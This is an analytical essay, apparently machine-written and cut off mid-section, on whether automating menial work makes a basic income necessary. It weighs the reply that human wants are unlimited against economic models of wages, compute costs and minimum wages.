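# Does automating menial work make a basic income necessary? The argument and the reply that human wants are unlimited

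## The argument for a basic income after automation, and the objection to it

A basic income is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test and no duty to work. Supporters defend it on several grounds, including personal freedom and a simpler welfare system. Another argument is that machines will take over menial work (low-paid work, mostly routine manual or service tasks, that needs little formal training), the people who did it will need another source of income, and a payment to everyone looks like the easiest way to provide it. Critics reply that people always want more than they have, so there will always be work to do.

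AI has brought the argument into mainstream politics. In *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income Security*, Mureithi (2026) reports that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, traditionally cautious about a basic income, now says the question deserves serious consideration, and that his digital minister has suggested a basic income could cushion the disruption.

In plain steps, the argument runs:

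1. Machines take over menial work.
2. Some of the people who did that work then cannot find any job.
3. Society should support people who cannot find a job.
4. Paying everyone a basic income is the simplest way to support them.

Hence governments should pay everyone a basic income.

Hardly anyone in the debate disputes that machines will take over much menial work, or that people who cannot earn a living deserve help. The two sides disagree about whether automation will leave anyone without a job and, if it does, whether a payment to everybody is the simplest response.

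### Wilde's machines and Keynes's new disease

The hope that machines would do the drudgery is much older than computers. Oscar Wilde set it out in an 1891 essay, later reissued as *The Soul of Man* (1900). He wanted machines to work the coal mines, stoke the steamers, clean the streets and run messages on wet days. He thought no one could keep their dignity while sweeping a slushy crossing for eight hours in an east wind. He also saw that when one man owns a machine that does the work of five hundred, the five hundred lose their jobs and go hungry while the owner keeps everything the machine makes. Wilde proposed common ownership of the machine rather than a cash income, and he dismissed charity as a "ridiculously inadequate mode of partial restitution".

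John Maynard Keynes gave the danger its usual name, technological unemployment, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). It arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Keynes thought it was a temporary phase of maladjustment, but in the present debate the term usually means lasting joblessness. Keynes's biographer Skidelsky (2012) points out in *Labour's Paradise Lost* that both kinds differ from the unemployment of a slump. A slump ends, and governments have tools for ending it sooner, but a worker whose trade has gone for good gains much less from a recovery.

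### "Most people" or "some people"

In *Automation, Basic Income and Merit* (2020), the philosopher Katharina Nieswandt sets out a shorter and more ambitious version of the argument, which she calls the "UBI-after-work argument" (UBI is short for universal basic income). It holds that automation will make most human work superfluous, that superfluous workers should be supported, and that some of the gains from the automated economy should therefore fund a basic income. Nieswandt rejects the first premise and therefore the second. She argues that competing firms use better machines to make more goods, and gives the example of a shoe factory that doubles its output and keeps its staff.

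Part of her case is out of date. She answered the objection that AI might take over new occupations as fast as they appear by saying that researchers expected neural networks to remain useful only for narrow and highly repetitive tasks. But Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, reports in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies, including his own. Programming is not a narrow or repetitive task. Her argument about how firms behave does not depend on the forecast about neural networks, so it needs a separate answer.

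The step-by-step version above assumes much less than Nieswandt's, which requires most work to become superfluous. For that to happen, total demand for human labour would have to collapse, and no earlier wave of machinery caused this. The step-by-step version requires only that some people end up without a job because the new jobs do not suit them. The jobs may be in another city, or require years of study or a healthy back. This can happen while total employment holds steady or even grows.

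Mureithi reports that Andrea Nahles, who runs Germany's Federal Employment Agency, thinks AI could eliminate about 800,000 jobs over fifteen years and that a similar number may appear. On those figures, the premise that most work will disappear is false. The premise that some people will be left without work may still be true, since a 58-year-old insurance clerk will not automatically have the skills the new jobs require.

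Some firm opponents of the stronger premise accept the weaker one. The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, calls the prospect of a fully automated economy "somewhat fantastical" and attributes the fear of falling job numbers to the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. Yet it backs a basic income, preferably as a negative income tax, because it thinks moving between jobs has become harder. A hand weaver could learn to run a loom at work, while a taxi driver who wants to write software needs formal training. The institute therefore expects more structural unemployment, which is joblessness from a mismatch between workers and vacancies. In *Basic income after automation?*, a shorter version of her case for general readers in The Conversation, Nieswandt also grants that technology can cause temporary unemployment. How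 much that concession matters depends on how long "temporary" is, since ten years would take the insurance clerk past retirement.

The weaker premise, that automation will put only some people out of work, is easier to defend but makes a basic income harder to justify as the remedy. If most people were out of work, paying everyone would differ little from paying those in need, and Nieswandt observes that means tests would then be superfluous. If only some people are out of work, it is fair to ask why everyone else should be paid too.

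### The objection that wants have no limit

The main reply to the argument is that human wants never run out. David George of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, wrote in May 2026 that "human wants and needs are anything but fixed." George (2026), *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, argues that when machines make something cheaper, buyers spend the savings on other things, such as travel, health care or pets, and firms hire people to supply those things, many in jobs that nobody had imagined. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, has made the same case online as @pmarca and credits the economist Milton Friedman with the idea that wants are infinite.

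This objection applies to the claim that displaced workers cannot find any job. It is compatible with the claim that machines will take over menial work, which George expects and welcomes. It also has no bearing on whether or how society should support people without work.

The objection disputes the prediction that most work will become superfluous. Total demand for labour need not fall if spending always moves on to something new and people have to supply it. The objection depends heavily on the second condition, because unlimited wants for goods create demand for human labour only as long as machines do not supply the new goods too.

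The objection is weaker against the prediction that some people will find no job. It shows at most that there will be vacancies, not that a particular former warehouse picker can fill one or that the wage will cover the rent. @pmarca admits this when he says a critic could believe that new wants will appear but most people will be unable to adapt to the work they bring. George also expects "painful transitions" and supports retraining. He disputes the prediction of permanent unemployment across the whole economy, and someone who predicts only that some people will find no job can agree with him about that.

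Another argument for a basic income is that it would sustain consumer spending. The futurist Martin Ford, quoted in Mureithi (2026), *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, argues that if jobs stop giving consumers purchasing power, something else must do so or demand will fail. Nieswandt objects to this kind of argument that if factory owners hold all the wealth, they must pay for the whole basic income that their former workers use to buy shoes, so they might as well hand out the shoes. She seems right that such a scheme does not make the owners as a group any richer. But this does not weaken the argument from need, because the former workers would still lack shoes without help.

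### What each payment does

The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), the main international association on the subject, defines a basic income in *About basic income* as a regular cash payment to every individual, rather than to households, without a means test or work requirement. BIEN does not specify the amount. Nieswandt adds that the payment must cover basic needs. Her definition is better for the argument from automation, because a person who may never earn again cannot live on a payment meant only to supplement other income.

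Suppose the basic income is $1,000 a month. Someone with no earnings has $1,000, a part-time cleaner who earns $800 has $1,800, and a manager who earns $6,000 has $7,000. Taxes then recover part of the money, and the manager may well pay more in tax than she receives in basic income.

A guaranteed minimum income tops up low incomes to a floor, with a payment that shrinks as earnings rise. A negative income tax is one form of it. If the floor is the same $1,000 and the government withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned, the person with no earnings again has $1,000. The cleaner, who earns $800, gets $600 and has $1,400 in total. The manager gets nothing, because the payment reaches zero at earnings of $2,000. If the government withdrew a full dollar for each dollar earned, the cleaner would have $1,000 whether she worked or not.

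The difference between the two schemes depends on how many people are out of work. In a town of a hundred adults, where ten earn nothing and the rest earn more than $2,000, the guaranteed minimum income pays out $10,000 a month and the basic income $100,000. If sixty adults are out of work, the figures are $60,000 and $100,000. These are gross payments, and the taxes that fund them change the comparison considerably, but in this example the choice of scheme matters less as unemployment rises.

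### Rival remedies

Critics who accept that some people will lose out usually propose one of three remedies other than a basic income, each based on a different explanation of why a person is out of work.

People who propose job creation assume that an unemployed person is able and willing to work but that no employer is hiring for what she can do. The state can then subsidise employers to hire her or hire her itself. The most ambitious version is a job guarantee, a public promise of paid work to anyone in a defined group who wants it. Scott Alexander rejects this idea in *Basic Income, Not Basic Jobs* (Slate Star Codex, 2018).

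Retraining, by contrast, assumes that jobs are available and that the person lacks the skills for them. It fails if there are no jobs at the end of the course, or if the person cannot learn the skills they require. Disability provision is for people whom illness or impairment keeps from working, regardless of what jobs or training are available.

Most of the claimed simplicity of a basic income comes from not having to diagnose why someone lacks work. The reasons are often mixed. A fifty-six-year-old warehouse picker with a bad back, in a town with two large employers, might be classed as lacking work because of low demand, his skills or his health, and an official who picks the wrong reason sends him to the wrong programme. He would get a basic income whatever the reason, because everyone does. The standard complaint is that, for the same reason, the money also goes to millions of people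 who have no such problem. A basic income also does nothing in itself to find him work if he wants it.

### Three meanings of "necessary"

Someone who says that automation makes a basic income necessary may mean that only a basic income would keep displaced workers out of destitution. That is a very strong claim, because a single alternative that worked well enough would refute it.

People who call a basic income necessary more often mean that it is the best remedy. They think other programmes would help, but that a basic income would reach more of the people who need it, or reach them at lower cost or with less intrusion. The reply that human wants are unlimited doesn't refute this, because a basic income can be better than the alternatives even when jobs are plentiful. The Adam Smith Institute takes roughly this position and would support a basic income even without automation.

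In the remaining sense, a basic income becomes necessary only if wages collapse. Amodei comes close to this view. He writes that if AI permanently drives down the demand for labour on a large scale, long-term income support for much of the workforce will probably be necessary, and he offers a basic income as one mechanism. The *Economic Policy Framework* from his company, Anthropic (2026), ties remedies to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, it recommends wage insurance (a temporary top-up for people who have to take a worse-paid job), training grants and better job matching. At about 10%, it recommends longer unemployment benefits. It lists a basic income only for unemployment above historical peaks, alongside public wealth funds and worker shares in AI companies, and Anthropic does not yet advocate any of these. It warns that retraining and job matching may fail if AI becomes a general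 substitute for human labour.

Even the conditional claim is mostly about income support in general, and a basic income is one way to provide it. Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and once advocated cash payments, no longer thinks fixed payments alone would be enough. He now favours giving citizens a stake in AI-driven wealth, which is closer to Wilde's common ownership than to a monthly payment.

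### What the argument turns on

Five factual questions decide how much of the argument holds up.

- Does work persist? Wants may be unlimited and wages still fall below what it costs to live, if machines can meet the new wants more cheaply than people can.
- Who is left out? Steady total employment can hide people who never work again, and it matters how many there are and for how long.
- What do cash payments do to the people who get them, above all to their willingness to work?
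- What do job creation, retraining and disability benefits do for the people they are meant to help?
- What does each remedy cost, once taxes and existing benefits come into the sum?

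## Theory: whether unlimited wants keep wages above the cost of living

### Why lost jobs usually come back as other jobs

People who commit the lump-of-labour fallacy overlook two forces that create new work when machines take over some of the old. First, as George describes, buyers spend what they save on cheaper goods on other things. Second, people who lost their jobs look for new ones, which pushes wages down until employers start hiring for tasks that were not worth paying for before. In a well-functioning market, both forces continue until everyone who will work at the going wage has a job.

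Nieswandt shows part of this with the example of a shoe factory. Its 100 workers each stitch a shoe every twelve minutes, so they make 2,000 pairs in an eight-hour shift. The owner then finds a robot that stitches a shoe in six minutes and leaves six minutes of finishing to a worker. He could buy 100 robots and send everyone home after four hours on full pay, but 50 workers on full shifts could make the same 2,000 pairs for half the wages. He would earn even more by keeping all 100 for the full shift. They would make 4,000 pairs, and if each pair brings the same profit, he would earn twice as much as he would by sacking half of them. Nieswandt adds that even a factory owned by its workers could not keep the four-hour day for long, since its rivals would make shoes at half the wage cost.

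She allows that the owner will lay people off if the market is already saturated and 4,000 pairs won't sell. But this exception weakens her argument less than it seems to. Suppose a pair sells for $10, all of which goes on wages, so each worker earns $200 a day. Once every factory has robots, competition cuts the price to $5 (leaving aside what the robots cost). If buyers then want only 2,600 pairs, the factory needs 65 workers, and 35 lose their jobs. Buyers' daily spending on shoes falls from $20,000 to $13,000. The $7,000 they save would pay 35 people $200 a day to do something else.

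The argument depends on unlimited wants because buyers who already had everything they wanted might not spend the $7,000 at all. George thinks that fears of mass unemployment make sense only if "human wants and ideas suddenly freeze at the exact moment intelligence gets cheap." He concedes in a footnote that people want only so much of some goods, since few households need a third car. But he finds it absurd that demand for thinking could be near its limit, with so much left to do in robotics, space and biotechnology. In *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, Lichtenberg (2026) notes that George's firm has invested billions in AI companies and would suffer if the public came to see AI as a job-killer. He adds, fairly, that this does not make the argument wrong.

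### Demand for goods and demand for people

The 35 shoemakers get the $7,000 only if people are the cheapest or best suppliers of whatever the buyers want next. Nieswandt's owner keeps his staff because the robot cannot finish a shoe. If next year's robot can, he will meet any further demand for shoes by buying more robots.

Suppose a robot can clean as many hotel rooms in a day as a human cleaner, equally well, for $200 a day including the cost of the machine. No hotel will pay the cleaner more than $200 a day. If the cost of the robot falls to $20 a day, the most she can earn from cleaning also falls to $20, and if she needs $40 a day for food and rent, she cannot live on it. This is true however many rooms people want cleaned, because a hotel with ten times as many rooms will rent ten times as many robots at $20 each.

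The cleaner could still earn enough to live on in three cases. She may find a job that machines do badly or at great expense. Robots may be so scarce that extra demand drives up the price of renting one, and her wage with it. Or the same machines may make food and housing so cheap that she can live on $20. Most of the theoretical dispute is about how long any of these conditions would last.

Useful work provides an income only if somebody pays for it. In *Technological Underemployment*, published on Continuations, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger, who supports a basic income, gives the example of sailing. Sailors once earned a living from it, but most people who sail now pay to do so. He also points out that the $7,000 in savings goes to people who still have an income. Someone whose income has dropped to zero gains nothing from cheaper shoes unless the shoes are free.

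### When labour becomes redundant

Lichtenberg also reports that the economist Anton Korinek told *The New York Times* in February 2026 that labour would become "optional for the economy" if companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work that people can. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, set out what would have to be true for this to harm workers and distinguish three concerns.

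- **Labour-saving progress.** A new technology reduces the demand for labour at given prices and wages. Pay then falls in absolute terms even though output grows, as long as people do not respond by offering less work. This is worse than a fall in the labour share (the part of national income paid for work), which can happen while wages are still rising, only more slowly than output.
- **Perfect substitutability.** Whatever work people do, some number of extra machines could produce at least as much without them. The cost of those machines does not matter here.
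- **Economic redundancy.** The machines that could replace a worker cost less than the worker's subsistence cost, which is what a person must spend to stay alive and able to work.

Let *F*(*ℓ*, *m*) be the output from *ℓ* units of labour and *m* machines, let each machine cost one unit to use, and let *c*₀ be the subsistence cost of one unit of labour. Perfect substitutability means that for any *ℓ* and *m*, some number of extra machines Δ*m* gives *F*(0, *m* + Δ*m*) ≥ *F*(*ℓ*, *m*). Redundancy also requires that Δ*m* < *c*₀*ℓ*.

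The cost condition matters because a robot that could do any job would be a perfect substitute for people, but at a million dollars a day it would not threaten anyone's wage. Costs can fall quickly, however. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that if the cost of replacing a worker halves every two years, it takes 2 log₂(*c*ₘ/*c*₀) years to fall from a starting cost *c*ₘ to the subsistence cost *c*₀. A fall from $1 billion to a subsistence cost of $1,000 would take about 40 years. At the same pace, the cleaning robot would go from $200 to $40 a day in less than five years. But they borrow the halving rule from computer chips, and the arms, motors and batteries of a cleaning robot may not follow it.

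Korinek and Juelfs also describe a weaker form of redundancy, in which the economy still needs some workers but the market wage falls below the cost of living. In their example, a worker has to press the machines' on-switch every morning. Nothing gets made without that worker, so machines are not perfect substitutes for labor, but hiring a second person to press the switch adds nothing to output. If enough people compete for a few such jobs, the wage can fall below the cost of living.

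This weaker form matters most to the argument about menial work because it requires only that the remaining tasks be too few for the people who can do them, not that machines can do everything. It also doesn't have to affect everyone at once. Former cleaners and warehouse pickers could crowd into the few jobs open to them while surgeons prosper.

Whether a worker can live on her wage depends on the cost of living. If automation cut the cleaner's living costs from $40 to $15 a day, she could get by on $20. Korinek and Juelfs accept that consumer prices may fall, in which case labor becomes redundant only if wages fall faster. They think this is likely if machines keep improving relative to people at turning energy and raw materials into goods.

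They answer the lump-of-labour charge by saying they never claimed jobs would run out. They agree that markets can always create jobs if wages fall far enough, but deny that the new jobs must pay a living wage. This seems to be the right reply, and it shows that much of the popular debate misses the point.

Korinek and Juelfs also answer Martin Ford's worry that demand will fail if people no longer earn wages to spend. They reply that people can also spend profits, rents and government payments, and that demand need not come from consumers at all. An economy could use all its output to build more machines, such as servers. That would be a strange economy, but no economic law rules it out, so workers cannot count on their employers' need for customers to hold up their wages.

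### Comparative advantage and the price of a robot's day

Many economists would say that this leaves out comparative advantage, which means being relatively better at one task than at others, even if someone else is better at all of them. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) uses the textbook example of an investor who types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary, because any hour he spent typing would be an hour not spent making deals. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, so there is always some task worth leaving to a given person.

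Smith applies this to AI on his blog, Noahpinion. Suppose some computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, using it for the appointment gives up $1,000 of value, so the human should see the patient. When Smith republished the post in 2026, he stressed that he had called this outcome possible, not certain. It would require a limit that applies to AI and not to people, just as the investor's working hours limit him and not his secretary. Smith thinks the supply of computing power is such a limit.

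The principle of comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but not what the task pays. For example, another robot might clean 100 rooms or pack 1,000 parcels a day, while a worker can clean 10 rooms or pack 20 parcels. Each room cleaned means ten fewer parcels packed by the robot but only two fewer by the worker, so the worker has a comparative advantage in cleaning. If there are enough robots to do some of each job, cleaning a room must pay as much as packing ten parcels, or the owners would move all their robots to the better-paid job.

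Now suppose that packing a parcel pays 20 cents. Cleaning a room then pays $2, and the worker earns $20 a day, where packing would have earned her $4. Specialising has raised her pay fivefold, but she is still $20 short of the $40 she needs. If packing paid $2 a parcel instead, cleaning a room would pay $20 and she would earn $200 a day. Her comparative advantage and the productivity gap between her and the robot are the same in both cases. Only the value of a robot's day has changed, from $200 to $2,000.

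The disagreement is about the price of machine time. Smith expects it to keep rising, because a society that AI has made rich will always have something more valuable for AI to do. In that case, unlimited wants help the cleaner as long as manufacturers can't build robots fast enough to keep up with demand. If they can keep adding robots cheaply, the price of a robot's day settles near the cost of supplying one, and extra demand leads to more robots rather than higher wages.

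Barnett (2025) makes the pessimistic case in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, using a standard formula for output, *Y* = *A L*ᵃ*K*ᵇ, where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is *aA L*ᵃ⁻¹*K*ᵇ. Since *a* is less than one, the wage falls as *L* grows if *K* and *A* stay fixed. AI that can do any job in effect adds workers. If *a* is 0.6, a tenfold increase in labour cuts the wage by about 60%.

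But other things would change, as Barnett says, because AI would also help to build factories and invent better methods. Even if capital grew as fast as labour, though, the supply of land would not. If land accounts for a tenth of output, a tenfold increase in both labour and capital still cuts wages by about 21%. A 26% improvement in technology would cancel that, and Barnett thinks wages could well rise for many years after AGI arrives, but he doubts that they could rise indefinitely. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would raise productivity by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, wages depend on the scarcity of land and energy, and the owners of AI systems may outbid people for both.

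Barnett puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and about two in three within 100 years. These are guesses, and he says they concern wages rather than well-being, because people could live on dividends or government payments.

Smith agrees about land and energy more than the title of his post suggests. Only AI is limited by computing power, but people need energy too, and he grants that AI could bid up the price of energy until many people cannot afford food. He wants governments to limit how much energy and land data centres can use. He also thinks the danger may never arise, because the cost of chip factories may limit AI before energy does. On his account, comparative advantage protects wages only if a limited supply of chips or government action keeps AI from taking the resources people need to live.

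### Restrepo's model: wages tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models where automation might lead in the long run. He assumes that AI can do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He also assumes competitive markets, in which workers and the owners of computers earn what their labor and machines add to output.

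He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, growing food or advancing science, is necessary for output to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, design and customer support, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. In the model, computers eventually take over all bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people, because compute is more useful elsewhere.

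Restrepo explains why comparative advantage does not rule this out. If people specialised in some of the bottleneck work and AI in the rest, the human part would stay the same size while the AI part kept growing, but the economy needs all bottleneck work to grow together. So AI has to do some of every essential task, and its costs then set the price of each one, as the robot's did for rooms and parcels.

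A worker's pay depends on the compute she saves. Suppose a computer needs 1,000 units of compute to do an hour of an accountant's work, and each unit could produce three cents of output elsewhere. An hour of her work frees $30 worth of compute, so she earns $30. In supplementary work that has not been automated, people earn less than the value of the compute needed to replace them. If they earned more, automating their work would be profitable.

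If the model is right, pay need not follow education. Tidying a cluttered bedroom feels easy to a person but may take a machine a great deal of computing, while arithmetic takes a machine almost none. Some menial workers could therefore be better protected than some professionals, at least until the necessary compute gets cheap.

In this model, wages can hold steady while labour's share of income falls almost to zero. Suppose all human work is equivalent to 100 units of compute. If computers supply another 100, workers get about half of national income. If computers supply 10,000, workers get about 1%, though they may be no poorer than before. Restrepo cites an estimate that the world's compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, against 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain, which would make labour's share practically zero.

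Smith expects the value of compute in its best use to rise forever, but in Restrepo's model it settles at a constant level, and so do wages. People still want more and the economy still grows, but the growth comes from extra compute, and the income from it goes to the owners of the computers.

Restrepo nevertheless concludes that average wages would be higher than before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If the AI economy paid them less than they could make there, their leaving would raise total output, which contradicts the assumption that competitive markets already use everyone efficiently. So total wages cannot be lower than before AGI.

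This holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, as Restrepo acknowledges. People in a zone without AI would have to bid against data centres for fields, buildings and fuel. Restrepo answers that AI would help to expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that wages and rents together would rise in any case. But that combined gain could go to landowners, which would not help a cleaner who rents her flat. The result also concerns total pay, so average pay could rise while pay for menial work collapsed.

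In *Discussion*, a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation. Today's economy lies in between, and moving to full automation from there could lower wages even if his theorem is correct. They add that materials such as rare earth minerals may still limit growth, and that his assumptions leave out satiation, the point at which more of a good adds little or nothing to a person's satisfaction. They also worry that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to stop paying workers what they add to output.

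They also doubt that compute will keep getting cheaper at the old pace. Yearly gains in the performance of standard processors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Progress in AI chips has held up better but faces the same physical limits. However, they report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have. Slower progress would delay Restrepo's end state and make the transition to it more important.

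Restrepo describes two versions of that transition. If compute is the limit, AI takes over tasks gradually and workers have time to move. If know-how is the limit, each breakthrough takes effect at once. People whose work AI cannot yet do earn a large premium, which disappears when AI learns the last of their tasks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, compares this to the building trades, where workers on data centres earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32% more than those on other sites. High pay of this kind is weak evidence of what the same skill will earn later.

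### Korinek and Suh: do the hard tasks run out?

Restrepo assumes that AI will be able to do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, leave that open and ask how wages depend on it. They break jobs down into small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's expression, and rank them by the computing a machine needs to perform them. As technology improves, machines can handle increasingly complex tasks. Wages depend on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is, machines eventually reach it and can do all human work, but otherwise some work always remains for people.

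One reply to the claim that new wants will bring jobs nobody has imagined is that a new job may only recombine old tasks. Writing prompts for AI systems was a new occupation, but it consisted of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and trying again. A machine that can already do each of these tasks can do the new job as soon as the job exists.

Wages can fall long before machines can do everything, because automation affects them in two opposite ways. It raises wages by letting plentiful machines replace scarce workers, which increases output, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into the remaining tasks. At first the upward effect is larger. In one of the paper's examples, with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before that share reaches 91%. Until shortly before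 the drop, workers in such an economy would have good reason to think that automation was good for them.

More capital postpones the fall in wages by making workers scarce again. The outcome therefore depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment, and Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | What machines can take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise by about 2% a year, roughly in line with output |
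| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share quickly, but a long tail of hard tasks remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The dates depend on the assumed speed of automation, so they are illustrations, not forecasts. Korinek and Suh use "collapse" to mean that a worker earns no more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. They do not compare that wage with the cost of living. As with the cleaner, whether the worker can live on it depends on what the machine costs.

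Even an endless supply of hard tasks does not guarantee rising wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, with the values they use, long-run wages grow fastest when machines take over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Faster automation slows wage growth, and above about 18% a year wages collapse permanently because investment cannot keep up. Moderate automation is good for workers in this model, which fits the optimists' reading of the past.

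Wages do worse when some resources are fixed. Korinek and Suh model a scenario in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. When they add a fixed input such as minerals, which earns a tenth of income, wages peak after about 10 years, and after about 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital. In another extension, workers differ in skill, and a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while most workers lose. That comes close to the claim that only some people will be left without a living.

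Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, find better results for low-paid workers by estimating a model in which AI can also make tasks easier. In their model, AI raises average wages and narrows wage inequality under both slow and rapid progress, because people with fewer skills can do jobs that used to be out of their reach. The cost of adopting AI is highest for these workers, which reduces the benefit without removing it. This challenges the assumption that menial workers must lose. But an easier job helps a former cleaner only while employers still want a person to do it. If a machine can do the whole job for $20 a day, she faces the same problem as before.

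### How a minimum wage turns low pay into unemployment

Most of these models let wages fall as far as necessary, so everyone who wants a job has one. In real labour markets, wages cannot always fall that far. Suppose the legal minimum wage is $60 a day and a cleaning robot rents for $20 a day. The hotel cannot legally pay the cleaner $20 and will not pay her $60, so it rents the robot and she has no job. Without the minimum wage, she would have a job that she could not live on. The same technology would therefore lead a country with the minimum wage to report unemployment, and a country without it to report poverty among people in work.

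The lump-of-labour argument relies on falling wages to create new jobs, but a legal minimum wage limits how far they can fall. Wenger points out that wages have a floor even without a law, because people have to eat and pay rent. Someone offered $20 a day may also have to spend more than that on bus fares and childcare. Unemployment benefits set a floor too if they pay more than the job on offer.

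This already happens on a small scale. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that in Western countries the market wage of some people with cognitive disabilities is well below the legal minimum. Employers there still have unmet wants, and many have vacancies, but they have no work for these people that is worth the minimum wage to them.

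George's prediction of no permanent mass unemployment and Barnett's prediction of wages below subsistence could therefore both come true in a country with no wage floor. With a wage floor, the same fall in the value of labour would cause technological unemployment, contrary to George's prediction.

Korinek and Juelfs note that more generous benefits lead some people to stop working, which makes the remaining workers scarcer and may lift their pay back above subsistence. This works only where employers still need people for some tasks. It would not raise the cleaner's wage once robots costing $20 a day can replace every cleaner who quits. Abolishing the minimum wage would give her the job back, but she would still earn $20 a day less than she needs to live.

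## Theory: whether people will go on wanting work done by humans

A robot that costs $20 a day caps the hotel cleaner's wage only because guests do not care who cleans their rooms. If they would pay extra for a human cleaner, she could earn more than the robot costs, however well it cleaned. Unlimited wants could therefore still protect wages if enough of them were for work done by humans.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

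Keynes expected most human wants to be satisfied by now. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* he divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they feel only because satisfying them puts them above other people. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general level of wealth, but that rich countries would soon satisfy the absolute ones and turn their energies to something other than making money. He predicted that within a hundred years living standards would be four to eight times higher and people would share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, partly because most of them would be discontented with nothing to do.

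Keynes forecast growth well but overestimated how far working hours would fall. Swiss income per head is about six times what it was in 1930, according to *Keynes, AI and the punch clock*, by the think tank Avenir Suisse, but the full-time week has shrunk only from about 47 hours to 40, or 35 after allowing for holidays. Big Think reports a similar fall for the average worker in the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan, from 45–48 hours to about 38. Keynes had some reason to expect a larger fall. Factory workers worked 60 to 90 hours a week in the nineteenth century, as Gilmore shows in *The working week in manufacturing since 1820*, and the week had shortened quickly after the First World War, when the eight-hour day came in.

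Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, also reject the reasoning behind the forecast. In their global data, people of prime working age do not work fewer hours as countries get richer. Hours change because of schooling for the young, pensions for the old, and regulation and income support for everyone else. Pensions matter a great deal. Crafts (2022), in *The 15-Hour Week*, calculates that the time a person in Britain could expect to spend on leisure and work at home over a lifetime rose by 58% between 1931 and 2011, more than Keynes would have expected. The British did take much of their new wealth as free time, but mainly in retirement.

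Economists usually explain the long working week in one of two ways. One explanation is that wants kept growing. *Why is free time still so elusive?*, an article in The Conversation, mentions advertising that appeals to emotion, products designed to go out of date, and a stream of new and expensive goods. Business Insider reports that the Harvard economist Richard Freeman gives the other explanation, that each hour off costs more in lost pay when wages are higher.

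Only the growth of wants supports the claim that wants are unlimited. The rising price of free time depends on high wages, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if automation pushed wages down. A long working week shows that people want more income, but not that they will spend it on work done by humans.

### Why richer people might buy more human work

A human-intrinsic good is a good or service that people value partly because a human provides it, such as a live concert. The economist Alex Imas, of the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, makes the best-known case that such goods will keep people employed. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), he calls the part of the economy that supplies these goods the relational sector. He includes nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as the arts.

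His argument starts with farming. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now. Food got cheaper, people could eat only so much of it, and they spent the savings on manufactured goods and later on services. He expects AI to make most other goods cheaper, as tractors did with food. People will then in effect be richer, and richer people spend a larger share of their income on services they value partly because a human performs them. Such services resist automation even if machines can perform them.

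Imas relies on a 2021 study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who estimate that rising incomes account for more than 75% of past shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices for about a quarter. He also cites the American survey of household spending for 2022, in which the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education.

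The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that rich households eat out more, but there are very few restaurants without human staff that they could have chosen instead. They may be paying for the waiter's company, or only for the meal and not having to wash up. If they want only the meal, they will be happy for a robot to serve it once one can.

Starbucks tried something closer to the necessary comparison. It automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided this was a mistake. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with getting customers to stay longer, and the company is now hiring more baristas per store. But good seats are not a human service, and one company's change of mind does not establish how much customers would pay for a barista.

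### What people will pay for a human

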